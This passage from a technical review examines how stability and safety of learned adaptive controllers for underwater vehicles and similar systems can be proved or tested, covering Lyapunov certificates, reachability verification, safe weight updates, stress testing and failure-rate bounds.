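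Xargay and colleagues favour L1 adaptive control, which filters the adaptive correction so that fast learning can't produce fast commands. In these experiments it stayed stable and took about 15 seconds to recover, both when the aileron locked and when it came free. Tracking worsened for commands faster than the filter lets through, as the theory predicts. The proof for L1 control covers how the vehicle behaves while the controller is still adapting, which the classical proof mostly doesn't. But one of its conditions involves the unknown plant, so the designer still has to establish some limits on what the plant could be.

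Newer theorems include the unmodelled part explicitly. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows an unknown extra term of size at most

δ · (1 + size of recent outputs + size of recent inputs)

and proves stability as long as δ stays below a threshold, δ₀. If the plant model is a neural network, a deeper or wider network may fit the vehicle better and so leave a smaller unmodelled term. But a larger network's output can also change more sharply with its inputs, which lowers δ₀. Buying accuracy with a bigger network can therefore use up the tolerance that the proof depends on.

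### Gains that always place the poles in the left half-plane

Chaffre and colleagues make a more modest stability argument for the gain-setting controller they tried in a tank. A pole λ contributes a motion proportional to e^(λt), which decays if λ has a negative real part, that is, if it lies in the left half of the complex plane. Their formula gives negative poles for any positive time constants, so they write that the closed-loop poles will stay in the left half-plane whatever the network outputs.

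That is true of the formula's idealised unit-mass vehicle, provided that its thrusters respond instantly. Suppose that the network sets all three time constants to 0.2 seconds. The poles are then all at −5, and the gains are Kp = 75, Ki = 125 and Kd = 15. Now let the thrust lag behind the command with a time constant T. The poles become the roots of

T·λ⁴ + λ³ + 15·λ² + 75·λ + 125 = 0

and the Routh test requires 75 · (15 − 75T) > 125, or T < 0.178 seconds. With a longer lag, the vehicle oscillates about 1.4 times a second with growing amplitude, while the formula still places every pole at −5. The thruster motor, filters and communication delays all use up part of that 0.178 seconds.

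With no lag, and ignoring drag, these gains stabilise a vehicle only if its effective mass is below 9 kg. The BlueROV2's is 25.8 kg, so a designer would need to multiply the gains by an estimate of the mass. The loop is then stable for a true mass of up to nine times the estimate.

When the three time constants are equal, the lag must be shorter than eight ninths of their common value. A designer who has measured the thrusters could therefore forbid time constants that are too short. The safe range must be calculated from the real vehicle's lag and mass.

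Changing the gains during a run causes a different problem, which no restriction on individual gain settings can fix by itself. A small example in discrete time shows why. Let two numbers describe the state, and let the controller multiply them at each step by one of two matrices:

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

A discrete-time system is stable if its poles have magnitudes below 1. Both poles of both matrices are 0.5, so each matrix is stable when used alone. If A is applied repeatedly from (0, 1), the state becomes (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.125), and eventually shrinks towards zero. If A and B alternate from the same starting point, the state becomes (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and (4.5, 19.06), and in the long run it grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. Each matrix amplifies the state for a while before shrinking it, and alternating them repeats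 the amplification before the shrinking can take over.

The energy function for depth-holding illustrates this physically. If the network raises Kp from 20 to 80 while the vehicle is half a metre off target, the spring energy jumps from 2.5 to 10 joules. If it lowers Kp again as the vehicle passes through the target, where the spring term is zero, the reduction removes none of the added energy. Drag and the derivative term have to remove it before the next cycle, or the oscillation grows.

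The two standard remedies are to find one Lyapunov function that decreases under every gain setting the network is allowed to output, and to limit how quickly and how often the gains change. Chaffre and colleagues' controller behaved well in the tank, so its network evidently didn't produce a destabilising sequence of gains there, but the left-half-plane property doesn't prove that it never would.

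### A learned AUV controller compared with a Lyapunov-based one

For a fuller stability analysis, Chaffre and colleagues refer to an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Kohler, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *PID Tuning using Cross-Entropy Deep Learning*, simulated a six-thruster vehicle called the RexROV2 under a PID law with a known Lyapunov function. The vehicle is stable near its target if the gains satisfy several conditions, among them

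Kd > M, Ki > 0, Kp > Kd + (2/α) · Ki

where M is the vehicle's mass matrix and α a small positive constant that has to satisfy a further inequality.

These conditions guarantee stability but are much stricter than necessary. For the unit-mass vehicle above, with Kp = 75 and Kd = 15, they limit the integral gain to at most about 26, whereas the Routh test allows values up to 1,125. Kohler and colleagues found that the permitted range was so small that most of the benefit of adaptation was lost, so they trained the network without the conditions and then measured how often it met them.

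They trained it with the cross-entropy method, which tries 25 sets of network weights each round, keeps the best five and draws the next 25 from around those. The comparison controller used the same PID law with parameters chosen to satisfy the conditions. They tested both controllers without disturbance, with noisy measurements, and with noisy thrusters and a current.

The two controllers reached a similar level of "state stability", the percentage of time steps at which V was positive and falling. But the learned controller's gains violated the conditions, and its tracking was worse overall. In the two tests with noise or current, it matched the Lyapunov-based controller for about 500 time steps, or 25 seconds, before its error grew. The error may have grown because training episodes lasted 10 seconds and test episodes lasted 100. The learned controller held more of the six position and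 angle coordinates near their targets, although neither controller regulated depth successfully.

Kohler and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between stable states and forbidden gains reflects a conservative Lyapunov function, and the arithmetic above supports this. But even a figure of 100% of time steps wouldn't prove stability. The Lyapunov function V contains the gains, so it changes whenever the network changes them. Unless the calculation accounts for this, V can fall at every step while the state grows. For example, the matrices A and B each have their own Lyapunov function, which falls whenever that matrix is applied, but alternating the matrices makes the state grow without bound.

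The result also doesn't apply directly to the controller in the tank, because Chaffre and colleagues trained its network with a different algorithm and the controller sets its gains through time constants. Kohler and colleagues showed how to measure the stability of such a controller, and their measurements were mixed.

### Certificates found by training and checked by proof

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is difficult for a vehicle with complicated drag, and harder still when a neural network computes the thrust. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent V or h, adjusting it until the conditions hold at many sampled states. The result is only a candidate, because the conditions could fail between the samples.

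A separate program, the checker, then examines whole regions of states at once. It calculates the range of values dV/dt could take across a small box of states. If the entire range is negative, the checker has proved the condition for every state in the box. If the range is inconclusive, it divides the box and tries again. The checker stops when it has proved the condition for the whole region, found a counterexample (a specific state where the condition fails), or run out of time. Researchers add counterexamples to the training data, retrain and check again.

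The system dx/dt = −x + x³ illustrates the procedure. With the candidate V = x², dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴. A checker searching all states between −1.2 and 1.2 would find a counterexample such as x = 1.1, where V rises at a rate of about 0.5. Retraining could not produce a valid proof for that region, because a state starting at 1.1 diverges. Between −0.9 and 0.9, V falls everywhere except at the target, x = 0, so the proof succeeds. The resulting certificate applies to a definite region, and software can check during operation whether the vehicle is still inside it.

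For a barrier function, the checker has to verify that h is positive at all permitted starting states and negative at all unsafe ones, and that within the safe region h never falls faster than the barrier condition allows. In either case the engineer has to trust the checker and the plant model but not the training, because a badly trained candidate fails the check.

The main obstacle is the number of states. An underwater vehicle has twelve: three position coordinates, three angles and their six rates of change. Kohler and colleagues' PID loop has eighteen, because each integral term adds one. Dividing each state's range into ten parts gives a trillion boxes for twelve states and a million trillion for eighteen. A good checker avoids most of these by verifying large boxes in one step, but the number it must check still grows steeply with each added state. If the policy has memory, each memory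 value counts as another state. If the controller keeps learning during operation, the proof also has to hold for every set of weights that the updates could reach.

### Lyapunov terms in a training loss

Some AUV researchers use Lyapunov functions during training but don't prove afterwards that the controller is stable. Chaffre and colleagues describe a 2017 controller by Yu and others whose training loss, the quantity that training minimises, included a Lyapunov term. The controller tracked better than a fixed-gain PID controller. But training trades such a term off against the rest of the loss, so, as Chaffre and colleagues point out, it gives no formal guarantee.

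*When Motion Learns to Listen* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate version. The system generates candidate actions with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible commands step by step, and trains a network L as the Lyapunov function. A language model, GPT-4o, chooses the form of the function from a library to suit the task. The abstract describes the constraints as ensuring stability.

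The constraint applies to an average over a batch of recorded states. In a batch of 64, L could fall by 1 in 63 states and rise by 50 in the other, and the average change would still be negative. A Lyapunov proof doesn't permit that exception. The constraint also compares L for two actions in the same state, the recorded one and the one the policy now prefers, whereas Lyapunov's condition requires V to be lower at the next moment than at this one. The published algorithm doesn't check either condition across a region.

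In simulated data collection with a REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped AUV, the Lyapunov constraint improved results slightly. In extreme seas, with the best of three low-level controllers, the average data rate rose from 105.1 to 110.6 megabits per second, and that controller's average depth-tracking error fell from 1.59 to 1.52. Both changes are much smaller than the spread between runs. The trained function could still be useful for assurance, as a candidate Lyapunov function that a checker could try to verify.

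## Computing every state a vehicle can reach

Reachability analysis calculates every state a vehicle could reach from a chosen set of starting states, whereas a Lyapunov or barrier function can show that the vehicle stays safe without calculating where it will go. The analyst computes every command the network could give for the starting states, then uses the plant model to find every state the vehicle could be in one time step later. Repeating this gives a tube of reachable states through time. If the tube contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe in that model, from those starting states, for that length of time.

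### One step with one ReLU unit

Computing the tube exactly is usually intractable, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. Most tools therefore over-approximate it by computing a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may contain others. Even a network with a single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, shows the difficulty.

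Let x be how many metres a vehicle is below its target depth. Suppose that the water pushes it down by 0.3 m per step and the network lifts it by half of any positive x:

next x = x + 0.3 − 0.5 · max(0, x)

The seabed is at x = 1.2, and the vehicle starts somewhere between −1 and 1. From a negative start the unit outputs zero, so the next x is between −0.7 and 0.3. From a positive start the next x is 0.3 + 0.5x, which is between 0.3 and 0.8. The exact range for the next x is therefore −0.7 to 0.8, well clear of the seabed.

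This calculation had to split the set at zero. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative can cause another split, so n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces in one step. Every piece can split again in the next step. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), so no known method is fast in all cases.

An alternative that needs little computation is to give each quantity a range and combine the ranges. Here x + 0.3 is between −0.7 and 1.3 and the lift is between 0 and 0.5, so the next x is between −1.2 and 1.3. That range includes the seabed, but only because the arithmetic allows a vehicle at x = 1 to receive no lift, which never happens. An overlap is therefore inconclusive, since it can be a real danger or a by-product of the method. The excess also builds up. After a second step the range is −1.55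 to 1.6, while the exact set has shrunk to −0.4 to 0.7. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often had large errors of this kind.

One remedy is to split the starting set. If the analyst runs the same range arithmetic separately on −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the deepest result is 1.05, which proves the step safe. This example needs only three runs, but the number of pieces grows steeply with each added state variable, as it does in Lyapunov checks. The analyst can also describe the set in a way that records how the command depends on the state. Star sets do this with linear constraints, and they can represent the pieces of a ReLU network's output exactly.

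### An obstacle-avoiding underwater vehicle

In *Case Study: Safety Verification of an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020) used star sets to verify a simulated vehicle that avoids obstacles while inspecting a pipeline. Its controller is a frozen policy with two layers of 32 ReLU units. The inputs are the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, which is how near the vehicle would pass on its present course. The policy outputs a heading change and a speed, and a PID controller turns them into actuator commands.

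The full simulation was too complicated to analyse, so the team replaced everything except the policy. A network with seven layers of ten units replaced the sonar and calculated the policy's inputs from the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle. Another network replaced the nonlinear function that converts the policy's outputs into a heading change and a speed. A linear model with eight states, fitted to data from simulated manoeuvres, replaced both the vehicle and its PID controller.

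The team computed the outputs of all three networks exactly. The number of sets grew quickly, so after each one-second step they enclosed all the resulting vehicle states in a single box, which made the final result an over-approximation. The obstacle was a box with one-metre sides, and the vehicle had to stay more than 2 m from its centre. The distances below follow from the coordinates in the paper.

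| Starting distance | Miss distance on a straight course | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 8.2 m | 24 s | Safe |
| 49 m | 0.4 m | 30 s | Safe |
| 17 m | 3.6 m | 11 s | Inconclusive |
| 31 m | 3.7 m | 29 s | Safe, by a wide margin |

In the inconclusive case, the tube overlapped the exclusion zone at the eleventh second. A straight course would have missed the zone, so either the policy steered towards the obstacle or the tube had become too wide. One of the eight printed ranges of starting values is more than 400 times wider than the others, apparently because of a missing minus sign. If the calculation also used that range, the extra width could explain the overlap.

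### What the three proofs cover

Each starting set extended only 0.0001 either side of a single value in each state. The states come from the data fitting and have no direct physical meaning, but most of their values are hundreds of times larger than this margin. The three proofs are therefore only a little stronger than three simulation runs. Covering a range of 0.1 in every state would take about 4 × 10²¹ starting sets of this size, each needing its own run. Wider sets would reduce the number, but would also widen the tube and make inconclusive results more likely.

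The proof for one scenario doesn't carry over to others with the same distance and closest point of approach, although Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that it does. The policy would give the same command in each, because it receives nothing else, but a vehicle that is already turning responds to a command differently from one that is moving straight.

The plant model is a more serious problem. In a validation run, the position it predicted differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 m on average. The team considers this small for a vehicle 2 m long travelling at 1.5 m/s, but the safety margin is a better comparison. A corner of the obstacle is 0.7 m from its centre, and the bow is about 1 m from the middle of the vehicle. At the permitted distance of 2 m between centres, a vehicle pointing at a corner therefore has about 0.3 m to spare, half the average model error. The safety result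 for the last scenario is much more reliable, because the vehicle never came within 12 m of the obstacle's centre.

The 0.6 m is also only the difference between two models. The proofs include no current, and the network that replaced the sonar never misses an echo. A stronger analysis would add a bounded error to the sonar readings and to every step of the plant model, so that the tube also contained the real vehicle's behaviour. Software would then have to check at sea that the errors stay within those bounds. The tube would be wider, and some of the three safe results might become inconclusive.

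### A PID proof that extends to the source code

Engineers can prove much more about a PID controller. In *Case Study: Verifying Safety of a UUV Heading PID Controller*, McDonell, McDowell and colleagues (2018) wanted to show that an underwater vehicle's heading controller would never make the vehicle roll to an unsafe angle. They combined a hydrodynamic model of the vehicle with a mathematical specification of the controller and proved the property in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with continuous motion. They used Lyapunov functions, so they didn't have to track the vehicle's motion step by step.

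They then verified the program itself. The controller was written in SPARK, a language designed for proving programs correct, and a tool called GNATprove checked that the code met the assumptions of the KeYmaera X proof. This included checking that floating-point calculations, which round their results, preserved the intended PID formula. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' proofs cover a mathematical model but not the software that would run on the vehicle.

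The difference comes largely from the size of the controllers. A PID law fits on one line, while the obstacle-avoiding policy has 1,284 weights and biases that follow no pattern a person could use in a proof. But McDonell and colleagues point out that engineers add noise filters, gain scheduling and output limits to PID controllers in practice, and that each addition makes correctness harder to establish. Their proof also depends on the hydrodynamic model, just as the reachability result depends on its linear model.

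### Proofs without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that guarantees lasting only seconds are hardly enough for real vehicles. A car's cruise control, for example, has to be safe however long the trip is. Their method combines a proof in KeYmaera X with a check of the network.

For cruise control, the engineer defines an envelope, the set of commands allowed in each state. Full braking is always allowed, and any other acceleration is allowed only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. KeYmaera X proves that a car whose commands stay inside the envelope never hits the one in front. A separate tool then checks that the network's command is inside the envelope for every state in the range considered. The tool examines the network only once, so over-approximation can't build up from step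 to step, and the combined result holds for any length of time.

An AUV could use the barrier condition for staying above the seabed as its envelope. Proving that the vehicle can always satisfy this condition in a current or with a weak thruster would be the difficult part, and is harder than the equivalent proof for a car braking on a straight road.

Checking a network's outputs one decision at a time does not prove that the vehicle will stay safe, because commands that are each reasonable can still form a dangerous sequence. Several groups had verified individual decisions by networks for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Teuber and colleagues report that researchers nevertheless found trajectories on which such networks led to near mid-air collisions.

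In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues instead analysed the whole loop, using five networks with six layers of 50 units each. They proved that two aircraft at the same altitude stay safely apart in ten types of encounter. The starting sets were far larger than those for the underwater vehicle, with positions that could vary by, for example, 5,000 feet either way along one axis. The networks choose among only five turn commands, which probably helped. The team acknowledges that the ten encounters cover only some of the possible situations.

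### Raw sensor readings

The underwater policy took two numbers as input, but many learned controllers take in raw sensor data. *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested the limits of verification on a small car that steers through hallways using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range and had to stay at least 30 cm from the walls during a seven-second drive.

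Each beam makes the analysis harder because a small uncertainty about the car's position can leave it unclear which wall the beam hits, and the tool has to follow every possibility. With 21 beams, the team verified ten of twelve networks. With 41, they came close to verifying one, but two of its 100 starting subsets were unfinished after 24 hours. With 61, they verified none. One of the quicker 21-beam proofs took about 79 minutes for each half-centimetre of starting positions, or more than 50 hours of computing for the full range. Analysing the network took roughly a tenth of the total verification time, so speeding up that step alone would not have helped much.

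The team then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-beam networks, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the verified one. The ten verified networks completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall when most reflective surfaces were covered, and 64 when they were uncovered. Reflected beams never returned to the sensor, so it registered open space where there was a wall. The observation model used in the proofs did not include this fault. In the uncovered hallway, one network that the team had failed to verify completed eight of its ten runs, while a verified network with the same architecture and training algorithm crashed in all ten.

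The effort needed to verify a network was more informative than the verdict. Networks that needed very fine splitting of the starting set completed 12 of the 30 runs that verification did not cover, compared with 52 of 70 for networks verified with coarser splits. A network that needs fine splits is sensitive to small changes in its inputs, which probably makes it sensitive to sensor faults too. The samples are small, and the training algorithm accounts for much of the difference, but an engineer could record this effort without extra work.

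### How much the tools can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in annual competitions. One series tests networks in isolation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe eight teams working on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, cover the following year. A different competition analyses the network and the plant together, which is what a vehicle needs. In Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools attempted 12 such benchmarks, including these:

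| Task | States | Hidden layers | Time to cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 s and 412 s |
| Same robot, trained to be verifiable | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
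| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The quadrotor has twelve states, as many as an underwater vehicle, and two tools succeeded on it, so verifying a system of that size is now possible. But one of the two had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. A third tool could prove the result only for starting positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero, when the task called for 0.4. The docking task has only four states but remains unsolved because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target.

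Frequent control steps also make verification harder. Balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds takes 500 steps, and only one tool verified this benchmark, from a smaller starting set. Across all 12 benchmarks, the longest run that any tool proved safe from the full starting set was 20 seconds. An AUV controller that acts 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps in an hour.

No network in the competition had more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, whereas Chaffre and colleagues' gain-setting network for the BlueROV2 has 120 inputs. The competition networks also have no memory, which many learned adaptive controllers rely on. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues found almost the same verdicts in 2026. One tool cut the time for a double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but the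 added speed did not solve the open problems.

Changing the training may help more. For the robot in the table, the team trained the more verifiable network on sets of states instead of single points. One tool then needed about 2 seconds instead of 412. A developer who expects to need a proof should therefore consider this kind of training before building the controller.

### When the weights change

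A proof for a frozen policy covers only one set of weights, so it no longer applies once learning changes them. In the depth example, suppose learning reduces the lift from 0.5x to 0.2x. A vehicle starting at x = 1 then sinks to 1.1, 1.18 and 1.24, and hits the seabed on the third step, even though the proof for the original weights was correct.

The simplest response is to verify the new weights from scratch. This could work for a policy that engineers retrain between missions, if the original proof was feasible. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a way to speed up the new verification when the network's architecture hasn't changed. The verifier records how it split the old problem and starts from those splits, on the assumption that a slightly changed network will need similar ones.

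Neither approach is fast enough for a network that keeps learning during operation. The fastest tool took 33 seconds on the quadrotor, and a network that learned as often as the NF-15B's would have changed its weights more than 2,600 times in that period.

Engineers can instead prove in advance that every weight in a range is safe. In the depth example, if the lift is at least 0.25 times x, a vehicle above the seabed will still be above it after the next step. The weight can then change at every step without invalidating the proof, as long as the software keeps it at or above 0.25. Projection in classical adaptive control uses the same idea.

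For a network, a computer has to find the range of weights that is safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest box of weights around the current ones in which every network meets a specification. Any learning algorithm can then update the weights, and the software moves them back into the box if they fall outside it. The paper's tests were mainly on classifiers, with average accuracy as the specification, but a controller needs a stricter condition than an average.

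*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to policies. An engineer labels the unsafe actions in every state, and the software finds a box of weights for which the policy always chooses a safe action. To certify this, the software requires the combined probability of the safe actions to exceed n/(n+1), where n is the largest number of safe actions in any state that also has unsafe ones. If n is 3, the threshold is 75%, so at least one safe action must have a probability above 25%. The unsafe actions share less than 25%, so the most probable action is safe.

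They tested it on a four-by-four grid called Frozen Lake, where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. After the policy had learned a new arrangement of holes, they tested it again on the old one. The policy was safe in 10% of runs after ordinary retraining and in 60% with a common method for reducing forgetting. With the certified box, the policy was safe in every run and learned the new arrangement equally well.

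The method needs a finite list of states and actions, which a vehicle with continuous position and thrust doesn't have. A bigger limitation for adaptive control is that the guarantee covers only the old task. If an AUV loses a thruster, the certified box ensures only that its updated policy would be safe on the undamaged vehicle. To cover the damaged vehicle, the engineer would have to include the fault in the plant model before the mission and find weights that are safe in both conditions, which may not exist.

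## Failure searches, test counts and operating records

Exhaustive proofs cover seconds of motion under a simplified plant model. For longer missions, engineers mostly have to run the controller and see whether it fails. In simulation they can search for conditions that make it fail, but at sea or on the road they usually have to wait for a failure, and the number of runs without one limits what they can conclude.

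### Searching for the most likely failure

If a controller hits the seabed once in a million simulated dives, an engineer needs about three million random dives for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Adaptive stress testing replaces the random draws with a search. A reinforcement-learning algorithm takes control of the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor noise or other vehicles, and learns to make the controller fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop:

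1. The search algorithm chooses the disturbance for the next time step.
2. The simulator applies it, and the controller under test reacts as it normally would.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The algorithm converts this into a reward and uses it to choose disturbances in later runs.

The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total for a run measures how likely the whole sequence of disturbances was. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a version in which a run that ends in failure usually receives no extra reward, while a run that ends safely receives a penalty proportional to how far it was from failing. This penalty lets the algorithm learn before it has found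 any failures.

Suppose an AUV is 20 cm above the seabed and a sluggish controller lets it drift with the vertical current for four seconds. The simulator draws each second's current from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 cm per second. The vehicle would hit the bottom after either a one-second downward gust of 20 cm per second followed by three calm seconds, or four seconds of downward current at 5 cm per second. Leaving out a constant, the log-probability is −8 for the gust and −2 for the steady current. The steady current is about 400 times as likely, so the search should return that case, and the engineer should work on the controller's response to slow currents.

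The designer has to scale the penalty for missing the seabed so that plausible failures score higher than safe runs. A completely calm run has a log-probability of 0 and misses the seabed by 0.2 m. If the penalty were simply the miss in metres, this run would score −0.2, better than either failure, and the algorithm would learn to leave the vehicle undisturbed.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for likely failures because a search can almost always force an unlikely one, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. They tested prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X by searching for the most likely near mid-air collisions. Their tree search needs access only to the simulator's random number generator, so it works on software whose internal state is hidden. They also built a version that runs two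 systems side by side and looks for cases where one fails and the other doesn't. Applied to a learned controller and a PID controller, it would search for currents and loads in which only the learned controller fails. A comparison of average errors can hide these cases.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) stress-tested a ship's collision-avoidance system by training an adversary to steer several other ships. The adversary's reward discourages abrupt course changes so that the other ships behave plausibly. The adversary could also be effective against a different version of the collision-avoidance system, which would help developers who have to test every update.

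A simpler stress test raises one disturbance until the controller fails. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) increases the maximum payload from zero to twice the vehicle's mass. A non-adaptive controller performed much worse as the payload grew, while two adaptive ones kept high success rates. The underwater simulation studies lacked a test like this.

### Why the number of failures found is not a failure rate

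Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such searches generally cannot prove that no failures exist. The number of failures found also doesn't give a failure rate. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites a search tool that exposed 50 failures in 1,000 driving simulations, but the tool was designed to find failures, so this doesn't mean that 5% of journeys would end in one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that count failures without considering how often the test cases occur in the real world, or that ignore how similar the cases are.

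Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of more common ones. Suppose that one dive in ten comes within 50 cm of the seabed, that one in ten of those comes within 40 cm, and so on through six stages to contact. The probability of contact is then one in a million. With a thousand runs per stage, the engineer needs 6,000 runs instead of millions.

The estimate still applies only to the simulator. According to *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), failures found in a simulator often do not transfer to the real system. The paper's method corrects the simulator's predictions using a limited number of tests on the target system, then uses the corrected predictions to choose the next tests. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines in driving, manipulation and walking-robot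 tasks.

### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller outputs a schedule of five phases and the conditions for switching between them. Its developers had reported a 90.11% success rate on dry asphalt from one starting state.

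The team ran 1,152 trials in CARLA, a driving simulator. They varied the weather (and so the road's grip), how long the car had to settle before starting, two of the switching thresholds, the time of day, and how long the simulation continued afterwards. To pass, the car had to turn between 170 and 190 degrees and barely rotate or slide in the last half-second.

Of 1,152 trials, 195 (16.9%) passed. Of the 957 failures, 666 turned too little, 271 turned too far, and 20 turned the right amount but were still rotating or sliding at the end. A looser score based on the final heading ranked the worst setting best.

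The fall from 90% to 17% overstates the effect of road conditions. The team tried twelve combinations of the switching thresholds, which are part of the controller's own schedule, so it was often testing a controller it had deliberately altered. The time of day and the extra running time were not supposed to affect the car, which leaves 192 physically different settings with six runs each. Rain also makes up a quarter of the trials, whatever the local climate. The 16.9% is therefore the success rate across the chosen grid of settings, and a driver's chance of a successful J-turn could be much higher or lower.

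Chandra Shekar and colleagues simulated every combination in the grid to check a search that needs fewer simulations. The search tries the extreme combinations first, then repeatedly halves the interval between a pass and a failure to locate the boundary. It also tests the middle of the grid and the neighbours of every pass. They used the simulations to choose safe settings for trials with a real Mini Cooper. Heading change, sideslip and yaw rate matched between the simulator and the car, but forces and roll did not, so the simulator would poorly predict whether the car might tip over.

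### NASA's runway-centreline tracker

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, analyses a system for taxiing an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing. A fixed-gain controller uses these estimates to steer, so the sensing is learned but the control law does not adapt.

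Each simulated run takes about three minutes. Testing ten values of each of six variables, such as starting position, starting heading, time of day and image blur, would take a million runs, or nearly six years on one computer. Instead, He and Schumann fitted a statistical model to the runs completed so far to predict the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline. They used the model to choose new runs, concentrating them near the boundary where that distance reaches the limit of 40 feet (12 m). This produced a map of the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stays within the limit.

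The system's performance depended heavily on the time of day. The developers trained the network on images taken at 9 a.m. The system performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that apparently caused the network to make errors. A rule derived by He and Schumann allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., which seems to include half an hour of the period when the success rate was lower.

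They also compared two networks. One performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. When tested alone, each network made errors that the other didn't, but both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated those errors. Testing the networks without the controller would therefore have been misleading about how the system performs. The paper doesn't give the total number of runs or an overall failure probability, so it is mainly useful for showing where the system fails.

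### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a controller fails on each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on failure probability |
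|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The controller's failure rate may be far below the upper limit, but the tests have not shown that it is. In Chin and colleagues' pipeline simulation, two learned policies completed all 30 runs, which is still consistent with a failure rate of almost one in ten. For Chaffre and colleagues' ten tank sessions with a current, the limit is 26% even if all ten count as successes.

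Roche and colleagues' best policy reached all 15 waypoints with a payload, over five runs. A vehicle that loses control will probably miss several waypoints in a row, so it is safer to count runs than waypoints. With no failures in five runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 45%, compared with 18% if each waypoint is counted as a separate test.

Aviation engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. After T hours without a failure, the upper limit on the hourly failure rate is 3/T, so demonstrating that target takes three billion failure-free hours. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need 342 years. IOOS's *Hurricane Glider Coordination* (2026) reports that underwater gliders in a US hurricane-monitoring campaign spent a combined 3,932 days at sea in 2025. At that pace, the demonstration would take about 32,000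 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

Simulation could supply the hours. If 4,096 simulated vehicles, the number Wen and colleagues trained with, each ran at a hundred times real speed, they would complete the hours in ten months. But the limit on the failure rate would apply only to the simulated vehicle. Events that the simulator leaves out would probably cause far more than one failure in a billion hours.

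### Independence and unchanged conditions

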